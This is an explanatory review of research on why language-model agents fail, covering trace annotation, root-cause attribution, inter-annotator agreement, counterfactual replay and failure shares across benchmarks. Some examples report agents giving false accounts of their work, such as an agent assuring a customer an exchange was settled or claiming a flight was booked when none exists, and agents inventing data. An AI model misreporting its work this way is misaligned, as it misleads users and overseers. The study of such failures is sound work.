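# Why language-model agents fail: what annotated traces show, and how that compares with robustness tests

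## What is an agent trace, and what counts as the cause of a failure?

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, reads what they return, and uses that to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, browse the web and diagnose faults in cloud services. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more broadly as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy, and acts toward goals that a user has specified.

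Researchers study agent failures in two main ways. Some collect records of failed runs and label each with what went wrong. Others build robustness suites, which run the same tasks with and without deliberate disturbances (perturbations) and compare how often the agent succeeds. Similar perturbations, such as reworded requests or tools that time out, form a perturbation family. A suite is most useful if its perturbations resemble the problems that make agents fail in practice. What causes most failed runs: a changed or broken tool, a vague request, lost information, a misread request, poor coordination between agents, or something else? And do the perturbations in the suites resemble those causes?

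An agent runs in a loop. A program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model the user's request, the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as an order number. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model for the next step. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A failed run is therefore not necessarily the model's fault.

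A trace is the full record of one such run. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) annotates 170 failed runs. Its traces contain the messages, the tool calls, the tool outputs and whatever state of the environment an observer could see. *What is a trace?* (hamel.dev, 2025) also counts retrieved documents and the steps of every agent involved as part of a trace, though vendors of monitoring software use the word in different ways. Traces can be long. The retail customer-service runs in *AGENTRX* have a median of 36 steps, and the longest web-and-file run has 130.

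The conversation alone may not show whether an agent succeeded. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the database contains no reservation. If the trace omitted the final state of the environment, that run would look like a success.

### One failed run

In an invented example, a clothing shop runs an agent that can look up orders, search the catalogue and exchange items. Shop policy allows one exchange per order. A customer writes that the blue jacket in order W5521 is too small and asks for the same jacket in a large, also in blue.

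At step 1 the agent looks up the order but leaves the W out of the order number, and the tool returns an error. At step 2 it tries again with the full number and finds the order. At step 3 it searches the catalogue, which lists two large jackets in stock, item 4417 in blue and item 4471 in green. At step 4 the agent tells the customer that the large blue jacket is item 4471 and asks for confirmation, and the customer, who has no reason to doubt the number, agrees. At step 5 the agent exchanges the old jacket for item 4471, and the tool accepts. An automatic email tells the customer to expect a green jacket, and the customer complains. At steps 6, 7 and 8 the agent requests another exchange, this time with the right item number, and gets the same error each time because an order can be exchanged only once. At step 9 it assures the customer that everything is settled, but the green jacket still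 ships.

A symptom is the visible form of a failure. The symptoms in this run are the wrong jacket, the three identical rejected calls and the false assurance at the end. Someone who read only the last few steps might conclude that the agent gets stuck in loops, or that the exchange tool is too strict.

The root cause is the condition or error that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. Here the agent mixed up two item numbers at step 4. If it had read the catalogue correctly, the blue jacket would have shipped and the later problems would not have occurred.

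The critical failure is the first error in the run from which the agent does not recover. The missing W at step 1 was an error, but the agent corrected it at once, so the critical failure is the mix-up at step 4. One could argue for step 5 instead, because the agent could still have checked the number until the exchange went through. Barke and colleagues word their definition in two ways, as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent "does not recover". The first wording fits step 5. The second, which they use in their instructions to annotators, fits step 4.

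The root cause and the critical failure coincide in this run, but they can differ. A critical failure is a place in the trace, whereas a root cause is the reason the run failed, which may lie outside the agent. If the catalogue itself had listed the two numbers the wrong way round, the run would have gone wrong at about the same point, but because of bad data. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) covers such cases in its instructions to an LLM judge, a language model that labels traces in place of a human annotator. If a tool or the environment really was broken, the judge must attribute the failure to it, even when the agent also handled the problem clumsily.

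Barke and colleagues describe a real run in which the choice of definition changed which step counted as the cause of failure. A team of agents needed information from web documents, but at step 3 the browsing agent could not access them. The annotators of an earlier dataset, Who&When, marked that step as the failure. But the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, switched to an agent that reads files, and the run continued. Barke and colleagues placed the critical failure at step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open a paper it had saved, but looked in a location that did not exist. Early errors that a run survives, like the one at step 3, are common. In 44 failed runs of this multi-agent system, the annotators marked 295 failures, an average of 6.7 per run, and only one per run can be critical.

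Other researchers use different definitions. *Aegis* (2025) defines a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask and ignores slips that the agent corrects without harm to the outcome, so the missing W would not count. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* instructs its judge to find the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done, which, taken literally, is the missing W.

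### Five candidate causes and a sixth

The green jacket could have shipped for different reasons, and small changes to the story illustrate the five causes researchers most need to tell apart.

The environment may be at fault in two ways. In an environment change, a tool, interface, data source or page differs from what the agent was built for or expects. For example, the shop renumbers its catalogue overnight, and 4417 now means the green jacket. In an environment fault, the design is the same but a service is down, slow or returning errors, as when the catalogue search breaks off halfway and lists only the green jacket. It is hard to tell from the symptom whether the environment or the agent caused the failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, or it may have sent a valid request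 to an unavailable service. The service may also have sent back a malformed reply that the agent failed to check, in which case the paper allows a mixed label.

An underspecified instruction leaves out information that the agent needs to do what the user wants, as when the customer asks for "a large jacket instead" without naming a colour and the agent picks green. Barke and colleagues' checklist for this category has three questions: can one name a specific missing item, was it absent from everything the agent had received, and did the agent go ahead without it or fail to ask? Because of the last question, the label covers an omission by the agent, in this case not asking about the colour, as well as a gap in the request.

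Misread intent means that the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request, whether or not the request was complete. For example, the customer mentions that a friend's green jacket fits well and asks for that size in blue, but the agent orders the friend's jacket. This cause overlaps with the previous one, and researchers handle the overlap differently. Barke and colleagues make the two labels exclusive, so a run in which necessary information was missing does not count as a misreading. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats misreading as a symptom and the vague request as one of its possible causes. In one of the paper's examples, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls without end. That episode can carry both labels under the paper's scheme.

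Context loss occurs when an agent no longer has, or no longer uses, information it once had. The model works from the text that the harness sends it, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window. If the customer names the colour at the start and then spends thirty messages on a delivery address, the harness may cut or summarise the early messages and drop the word "blue". The word may also still be in the text, but the model doesn't use it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists insufficient context, wrong context and context miss as separate failure modes. Insufficient context is broader than context loss because it covers any essential information missing from the model's input, including facts the agent never received. Barke and colleagues have no category for lost context among their nine. An annotator using their scheme would have to label such a run as something else,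 perhaps a failure to follow instructions, so the absence of context loss from their results is not evidence that it is rare.

A coordination breakdown is a failure in how several agents share information, divide work or check one another. For example, the agent that talks to the customer might tell the agent that handles stock which size the customer wants but not which colour. This label also overlaps with others, since Barke and colleagues' checklist puts failed handoffs between agents in the same category as misread tool outputs.

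The original story fits none of these five groups. The customer's request was complete and the agent understood it. The catalogue was correct, its output was in the model's context, and no second agent took part. The agent matched the wrong number to the jacket. Such runs form a sixth group, plain agent error, in which the agent errs although the request is clear, the context is present and the tools work. Several of Barke and colleagues' categories fall largely within this group, including misinterpreting a tool's output, inventing facts, sending a malformed tool call, and skipping a required step despite having all the information. The group matters for any comparison with robustness suites because the agent failed without anything disturbing the task.

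A few failures do not fit well into any of the six groups. A user may ask for something that no available tool can do, or a safety filter may block an otherwise sound plan. Sometimes the test itself is faulty and the agent did nothing wrong.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers draw on four kinds of record, and each makes some causes easier to see than others.

In benchmark runs, agents attempt tasks that have a defined check for success. These runs give complete traces that others can reproduce, but the tasks are set in advance and any "user" is usually another language model. The checks can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after engineers repaired faulty grading and unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Many of the original failures were therefore not evidence of a weakness in the model.

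Logs of real sessions show what people ask for and how they react in the conversation, but not what they do outside it. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counted a breakdown only where the developer corrected the agent or objected. Their figures therefore exclude cases where a developer silently discarded the agent's code or fixed it by hand.

Incident reports from deployed systems document real harm, but they rarely include the steps that led to it, and they omit failures that an organisation caught internally or that nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues, who worked from 695 such incidents, note that the two public repositories they used do not record how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether it had to stop for approval. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures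 and caution that a failure rate cannot be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many runs went well. Most of their records come from security research, and they disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Still, 92 of the records describe failures that involved no attacker.

Bug reports expose defects in the software around the model, often together with the fix, but they contain little information about poor decisions by the agent. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults from the public code repositories of agent software. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms they counted were anomalies in the agent's behaviour; most of the rest were data errors, crashes and failed installations. Li and colleagues compared bug reports with failures described in research papers. In the bug reports, 77% of failures arose while the agent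 was carrying out its plan, compared with 31% in the papers. They do not interpret this as a difference in how often such failures happen, because a crash is much easier to see and report than a bad plan.

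## How do researchers decide why a run failed, and how reliable are their labels?

Researchers who study agent failures usually start by reading traces. Their method comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed in the 1960s to derive categories from the material instead of from a theory chosen in advance.

Researchers begin with open coding, in which annotators read failed traces and describe each problem in their own words. For the clothing shop's agent, they might write "mixed up two item numbers" or "repeated a call that could not succeed". They continue until further traces show no new kinds of problem, then merge the descriptions into categories. For example, "mixed up two item numbers" and "read the wrong row of a table" might both go under "misread tool output". They record the categories in a codebook, which gives each one a name, a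 definition, examples and rules for borderline cases. They then freeze the codebook, and several annotators independently label a new set of traces and measure how often they agree. If they agree too rarely, they revise the definitions and try again on other traces. Finally, an LLM judge with the codebook in its prompt labels the remaining traces, ideally after the researchers have compared some of its labels with human ones.

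Testing agreement on new traces matters because annotators who have spent a week arguing about fifty traces will tend to agree on those fifty, even if the written definitions are poor.

Researchers hand the last stage to a model because reading traces is slow. The three experts hired by In, Kim and colleagues for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) each took about 31 minutes per trace, and the traces averaged 33 steps. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues derived the 14 failure modes of MAST, the best-known failure taxonomy, from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators, then released more than 1,600 annotated traces. At half an hour each, one person would need about 800 hours to read them all.

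### Measuring agreement

Two annotators can agree often by luck, especially if most traces belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

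*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns agents that extract data from datasheets, provides a small real example. A person and a rule-based program labelled the same 27 traces as clean or problematic. The person called 21 clean and 6 problematic. The program called 3 of those 6 clean and otherwise agreed, so its totals were 24 clean and 3 problematic. They agreed on 24 of 27 traces, so pₒ is 0.89. By chance, both would call a trace clean 21/27 × 24/27 = 0.691 of the time and problematic 6/27 × 3/27 = 0.025 of the time. These sum to a pₑ of 0.716, which gives a kappa of 0.61. A program that called every trace clean would agree with the person 78% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

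For larger groups of annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Scores depend heavily on the question. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. Before discussing their differences, three experienced developers of multi-agent systems in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step. Four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on whether agents had grounded what they told one another (roughly, whether they had checked it).

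In and colleagues report the lowest agreement. They let their experts mark as many faulty steps as they liked in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often disagreed about strategy. If a question can be answered by searching the web or by writing code, an expert who expects a search will mark the step where the agent started to program as faulty, while an expert who accepts either method will not. In and colleagues conclude that many failures have no single correct attribution. That is plausible, but they also deliberately gave the experts no guidance about which strategies to accept. A codebook would presumably have raised the agreement, though partly by deciding such questions in advance.

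### The same failures, three leading causes

Annotators who agree on every label must still decide what to count. Suppose ten runs of the shop's agent fail and the annotators agree on every error. Some errors are environment faults, in which a catalogue search times out. Others are context loss, in which the agent loses track of the delivery address, sometimes repeatedly.

| Runs | Errors, in order | Critical failure |
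|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | environment fault, then plain agent error | plain agent error |
| 4 | environment fault, then context loss three times | context loss |
| 5 | environment fault | environment fault |
| 6, 7 | plain agent error | plain agent error |
| 8 | context loss four times | context loss |
| 9 | context loss three times | context loss |
| 10 | underspecified instruction | underspecified instruction |

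In runs 1 to 4 the agent repeats the search and gets its results, so the time-out is the first error but not the critical one. Three common counting rules give these shares:

| Counting rule | Environment fault | Plain agent error | Context loss | Underspecified instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error in each run | **50%** | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Critical failure in each run | 10% | **50%** | 30% | 10% |
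| Every error, as a share of all 21 labels | 24% | 24% | **48%** | 5% |

Based on a count of first errors, the shop should repair its search service. A count of critical failures would instead identify the agent's errors with item numbers as the main problem, and a count of every error would identify context loss. If each problem is counted only once per run, context loss falls to 30% of runs, because its ten labels come from only three runs. The four shares add up to 140% because a run can have more than one problem.

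The choice matters because real traces often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that 81.1% of 143 traces in TRAIL, a public set of annotated agent traces, have more than one marked error, and that the average is about four.

A study can also label either symptoms or causes. The run that shipped the green jacket made three identical rejected calls, so a scheme based on symptoms would label it "repeated step", while one based on causes would label it "misread tool output". In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize an early version of MAST because its most frequent failure was step repetition, which doesn't identify what a developer needs to repair.

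A study's list of categories limits which causes of failure it can report. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, sorted the failures of three systems by hand. The most common category was incorrect code (48%) for AutoGen-Code, which writes programs, and "critical trace miss" (53%) for RCLAgent, which diagnoses faults in cloud software. SWE-Agent, which repairs existing software, failed mostly through incorrect code (46%), looking in the wrong place (28%) and faulty edits (26%). Incorrect code was the most common category for both systems that write software, but the distributions otherwise have little in common, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the categories describe those tasks. None of the seven categories covers vague requests or lost context, a gap like the one in Barke and colleagues' scheme.

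Researchers also discard some failures before labelling. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed runs that failed only because of infrastructure errors, since the faulty step would be too easy to find. That makes sense for testing diagnostic methods, but such a dataset can't be used to estimate how often infrastructure errors make agents fail.

### AgentFail: replacing a step and running the rest again

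Ma and colleagues took their categories from the data and defined a root cause in terms of a test. Their dataset, AgentFail, contains 307 failures from ten workflows, five on Dify and five on Coze. On these platforms, users build applications by connecting ready-made blocks (nodes), such as a call to a language model, a document search or a branching rule. The workflows write and repair code, answer product questions, plan trips and produce research reports.

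Ma and colleagues produced 293 of the failures in AgentFail by running the workflows on 1,387 test inputs. The other 14 came from public posts by users. AgentFail therefore mostly shows how real platforms handle test questions, and one program-repair workflow supplies a fifth of the failures. The researchers checked outputs against known answers where these existed. For open-ended tasks such as travel plans, they used votes from several language models to decide whether a run had succeeded.

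Three annotators read the logs independently and noted where they were unsure. They settled the uncertain cases together, then checked one another's labels and discussed any remaining differences until they agreed. This gave each failure a single label, but readers can't tell from the final labels how often the annotators initially disagreed.

A node's action is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving all earlier steps unchanged, turns the failure into a success. The root location is where the earliest decisive action occurs. Going back to a point in a run, changing one thing and letting the rest run again is called counterfactual replay. In the jacket example, the mix-up at step 4 would count as decisive, but the missing W at step 1 would not.

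The annotators applied this definition by reading and judging. Ma and colleagues used reruns only in an automatic method, which they tested against the human labels. A language model first picks a few nodes that may have caused the failure. The program then replaces each node's output with a corrected version, reruns the workflow, and attributes the failure to the earliest node whose correction repairs the run. The method found the right location in 65.8% of cases with the reruns and 46.3% without them.

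Over half the failures began in nodes that run a language model or an agent. Agent-level causes were the most common, mainly limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly designed prompts. Structure-level causes, which concern how the nodes connect, came next, and most often involved missing input checks or badly arranged dependencies. Platform-level causes, such as network trouble and unavailable services, were the least common. However, the agent-level category includes more than the agent's own errors. A poorly designed prompt is a mistake by the person who built the workflow, and if it leaves out something the model needs, it is an underspecified instruction.

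A failure often appears at a different node from the one that caused it. This happened in 32% of cases, and in more than 10% of cases the two nodes were separated by more than 40% of the workflow's length.

Ma and colleagues also asked a language model to name the root cause, and varied the information they gave it. Without help, it matched the annotators in 9.6% of cases. This rose to 22.8% when it was given only the faulty node, 27.4% with only the list of categories, and 45.6% with both, which is still less than half. The unaided figure is low partly because a model that has never seen the categories can describe a problem sensibly and still miss the official label.

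### Naming the agent and the step

The Who&When dataset poses the narrower task of naming the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. It has 184 failed runs, some from a hand-built team of agents and the rest from teams assembled by software. In the original experiments in 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs. The step was harder to identify, with original accuracies that Naagarajan and Streif give as 25.5% for the software-assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-built one.

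Later methods did better. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on replays of failed runs and on runs with deliberately inserted errors. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps depend on which, then reason about what correcting each one would change, which improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. The highest published step accuracies that Naagarajan and Streif list are 52% for the assembled teams and 28% for the hand-built one. Long traces remain a problem, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier methods averaged around 15% on traces of ten steps and almost zero on traces near a hundred.

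Naagarajan and Streif compared such scores with rules that ignore the content of a trace. Always blaming the first step is right for 16% of the assembled teams' runs, and the best published method is right more than three times as often. For the hand-built team's runs, always blaming the last step is right 12% of the time, which beats the original result of 8.8%.

The last-step rule did far better on their own dataset of customer-service runs, where it was right 67% to 96% of the time in three subsets. Most of the agents there had stopped too early without doing anything that ruined the task, and the labelling convention places such a failure at the point where the agent gave up. To find out how often a decisive step existed, Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest action after which the correct result was no longer reachable. They found one in only 66 (11.1%) of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B,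 a small model from 2024. The share was much higher for failures by the stronger GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark, at 63% in retail tasks and 87% in telecom tasks.

The convention also partly explains why LLM judges did poorly on this dataset. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, picked the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline runs, and in 85% after the researchers told it that a premature stop counts as the decisive step. On another set, its agreement with the labels rose from 5% to 31%. In many of the earlier mismatches, it had picked out something other than the decisive step as the researchers defined it, usually the point where the trouble began.

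### How far to trust a language model's labels

Judges can also disagree about the kind of failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a run in which the agent reported that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge model labelled this an empty prediction, and another labelled it a wrong fact. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole traces sometimes identified broad categories correctly but did badly on fine ones. They had particular trouble deciding whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake, which they must do to label the critical failure.

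To test judges on a large scale, researchers need many failures with known causes, and the surest way to get them is to introduce errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* does this for 12,326 runs. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only insertions that turn success into failure, so the error at the labelled step did cause the failure. The dataset covers 18 types of error, but because the researchers chose which errors to insert, the proportions don't show how often agents make such errors on their own.

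Inserted errors can also be recognisable by their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found the inserted error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier that weighs the words of one step at a time, and cannot compare it with earlier steps, found the error in all 311. Four judges trained on the dataset's labels scored at least 99.7%. However, inserting an error had the side effect of ending the agent's written reasoning right after it, and all four had learned to rely on this. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, these judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

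On a dataset that mixes inserted and natural failures, the same kind of classifier located 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A judge's accuracy on inserted errors is a poor predictor of its accuracy on natural ones, and can be either higher or lower.

### Does agreement show that a label is right?

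If a study avoids these problems and its human annotators agree almost perfectly, there is a decent case for believing their labels, because independent experts who reach the same answer have usually noticed something real. AgentFail's labels also improved automatic repair, which would be unlikely if most of them were wrong. The repair system fixed 16.3% of the failed workflows when given no information, 34.9% when given the faulty node, and 66.8% when also given the cause. The share of previously successful inputs that its repairs broke fell from 13.9% to 2.8%.

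*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes the best argument against treating agreement between annotators as evidence of why a run failed. A person who reads a finished trace can see that something went wrong before the failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it. A second reader can't see this either, so their agreement doesn't show that the error caused the failure. The MAST study found that verification failures, where agents do not properly check their work, also appear frequently in successful runs. Annotators could therefore agree that a failed run lacked a proper check and still be wrong that it failed for that reason.

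Pakhomov and Nijkamp want causal claims to rest on an experiment in which researchers restore the run to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. Without such an experiment, or a check of the labelling method against cases tested this way, a study's percentages show only how often trained readers judged each cause to be responsible.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran such an experiment on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each of 13 recent models read a failed run and chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement action and, as a placebo, five times with its original action. The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try, and the diagnosis could be wrongly credited for that success. Restarting from a random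 step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found its email missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without that change. One model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then had no successes, compared with three for the placebo. Changes at at least two steps could therefore make this run succeed, and a benchmark with one official answer would have marked one of the useful diagnoses as wrong.

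In the same experiment, a model's correction raised the success rate by 48.1 points on average when the model chose the step that most of the others chose, and by 30.5 points when it chose a different one. Consensus was therefore informative about causal effect, but many minority diagnoses worked too. Ranking the models by how often they chose the consensus step gave a rather different order from ranking them by repairs, with a correlation of 0.43. The ranking by repairs is uncertain, since none of the differences in repair between models was statistically significant.

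Replay doesn't always identify the cause of a failure either. Canale and Soulis point out that the step where a correction works may not be the earliest cause. For example, a supervisor who corrects an item number just before the order goes out saves the run, but this doesn't explain the mix-up. And if either of two errors is enough to ruin a run, correcting only one won't save it, so testing steps one at a time finds no cause. For such cases, Wang and colleagues blame the step whose correction reduces the failure most. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each step contributes across different combinations of the others. It has so far validated this only on artificial examples with known answers.

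Restoring a run exactly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Once they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault.

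## Which causes dominate when each failed run is given one cause?

Counting only the critical failure gives each failed run one cause. Barke and colleagues applied this rule by hand to their 170 runs. Three annotators marked every failure in each trace and then chose the critical one. This took 20 to 24 minutes for an average trace.

In an instruction or plan adherence failure, one of their nine categories, the agent has the right goal and all the information it needs, but skips a required step or adds one that the rules do not allow. In a misinterpretation of tool output, another of the nine, the agent receives a relevant result and then contradicts it, overlooks a crucial part of it or miscalculates from it.

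### Four settings with different leading causes

The runs come from four sources. In τ-bench, a single agent with a written policy handles customer service for an online shop, and a language model plays the customer. Flash is a team of agents that diagnoses recurring incidents in real cloud services by following a troubleshooting guide. Magentic-One is a general-purpose team of agents that browses the web, reads files and writes code. The fourth group of runs comes from earlier datasets.

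An earlier version of the dataset, with 115 runs from the first three settings, breaks down as follows.

| Critical failure | τ-bench retail (29 runs) | Flash (42 runs) | Magentic-One (44 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted tool output | 24.1% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Instruction or plan adherence | 10.3% | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Underspecified intent | 27.6% | 19% | 0% |
| Misread intent | 24.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
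| Guardrails triggered | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| System failure | 3.4% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Invented information | 0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Request not supported by any tool | 6.9% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Invalid tool call | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

The full dataset has 39 τ-bench runs, and the fourth set adds 45, one of which has no label. In the larger τ-bench sample, underspecified requests account for 33.3% of critical failures, and system failures are below 3% everywhere except in Flash. Misinterpreted output is common in all four settings, at 20.5% to 34.1%.

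Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A shop customer reveals a request bit by bit, so the agent often has to ask for an address or the colour of a jacket. Magentic-One's tasks are self-contained questions with fixed answers. Only Flash works on live cloud infrastructure, where a query can fail because a database endpoint is down. Only Magentic-One works on the open web, where logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs stop an agent whose plan was sound. The annotators filed these obstacles under guardrails, together with blocks by safety filters. The system failure category covers only connection problems such as time-outs and unreachable services, so its share understates how often the environment stopped a run.

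### What pooling the runs does

The shares for all 170 runs follow from adding up the cases in the four settings:

- misinterpreted tool output: 52 / 170 = 31%
- instruction or plan adherence: 41 / 170 = 24%
- underspecified intent: 21 / 170 = 12%
- system failure: 8 / 170 = 5%

By this count, vague requests cause about one failure in eight and system failures one in twenty. But 13 of the 21 underspecified requests come from τ-bench and the other 8 from Flash, while 6 of the 8 system failures come from Flash. The pooled share is an average of the settings, weighted by how many runs the researchers took from each:

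pooled share = Σ (runs in setting × share in setting) / total runs

Suppose three quarters of a company's failures were retail conversations and one quarter were cloud incidents, and each cause kept the same share within each setting. Underspecified requests would then cause 0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 19% = 30% of its failures, and misinterpreted output 0.75 × 20.5% + 0.25 × 33.3% = 24%. This reverses the order of the two causes, although no agent behaves differently. The 170 runs are a convenience sample, with roughly 40 from each source, and were not chosen to match the work that agents do in practice, so the pooled 12% can't serve as an estimate for agents in general. Misinterpreted output is common in every setting, and this finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the mix.

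The counts in individual cells are also small. A single run changes a τ-bench share by 2.6 points, and the 14.3% for system failure in Flash represents six incidents.

Each cause's share of the failures also depends on the model. Barke and colleagues generated the τ-bench runs with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A current model may misread fewer catalogue listings, which would raise the share of every other cause even if those causes became no more frequent.

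Barke and colleagues also ran their automatic diagnosis on 1,022 traces from MAST, whose own categories centre on how agents work together. Plan adherence was the most common cause overall, though the mix of causes varied between agent systems. These labels are much weaker evidence than the manual ones. On τ-bench, the same method with GPT-5 as the judge matched the human category in 47% of cases. In the variants broken down by category, it never recognised an underspecified request, so a survey that relied on this judge would miss failures with that cause.

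### Software repair: flawed reasoning

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Professional developers had already discarded tasks with unclear descriptions or unreliable tests, so two of these causes, vague requests and broken environments, should be rare.

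The researchers sampled 150 issues that at least one of three repair tools had failed to solve. Two of the tools were agents and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Two of four annotators read each case independently, and pairwise kappas were between 0.72 and 0.77. Annotators could assign several failure modes to a case and recorded 342 failures in all, so the study does not strictly follow the one-cause rule.

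It attributes about 65% of cases to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to what it calls environmental friction. In one case of flawed reasoning, a crash report for the mathematics library SymPy pointed to the line where the program stopped. The tool patched that line, but the fault was in another file, which had passed on an empty list. In a case of missing knowledge, an agent passed security settings to a database program as command-line arguments, but the program reads them from environment variables.

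Environmental friction covers an agent's failure to deal properly with its surroundings, for example by starting the project's tests incorrectly. The test setup may have worked for someone who knew how to use it, so the 10% can't be read as the share of failures that a broken environment caused.

A tool's design also affected where it failed. In just over half of the issues it failed to resolve, Agentless made an error in finding the faulty code. The two agents could run tests and revise their work, and they made an error while doing so in about half of the issues they failed to resolve, such as repeating nearly the same edit or misreading a test result. On hard tasks, that share rose to 64% for OpenHands, one of the two agents.

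Liu and colleagues then tested whether better oversight would help. They added a second agent, also running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the first agent's plans and interrupt it when it got stuck. The pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no reviewer solved 7. This partly supports the diagnosis, because the reviewer criticized the first agent's work but did not repair the environment. However, the test doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, because OpenHands might have solved some of these issues on a second try without one.

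### Professional work: wrong strategy and missing expertise

The main causes of failure were different for a newer model on much longer tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam* from projects that professionals had completed in 55 fields. The projects included machining a part, parsing company filings and animating a character. They analysed the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, on the benchmark's public tasks. It fully passed 13.2% of those tasks.

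| Root cause | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| Stopped early or left out deliverables | 17% |
| Wrong output format | 10% |
| Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble operating a graphical program | 4% |

In a radiology task, for instance, an agent had to compare two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays. It delivered all three required files, but it had looked closely at only a few images and judged the rest using coordinates and rules of thumb.

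Language models did all the labelling. OpenAI's Codex wrote an analysis of each failed run, and GPT-4o assigned a category from that analysis without seeing the run. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. The boundary between the two largest categories is especially doubtful, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose a knowledge gap whenever a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would also avoid many wrong strategies.

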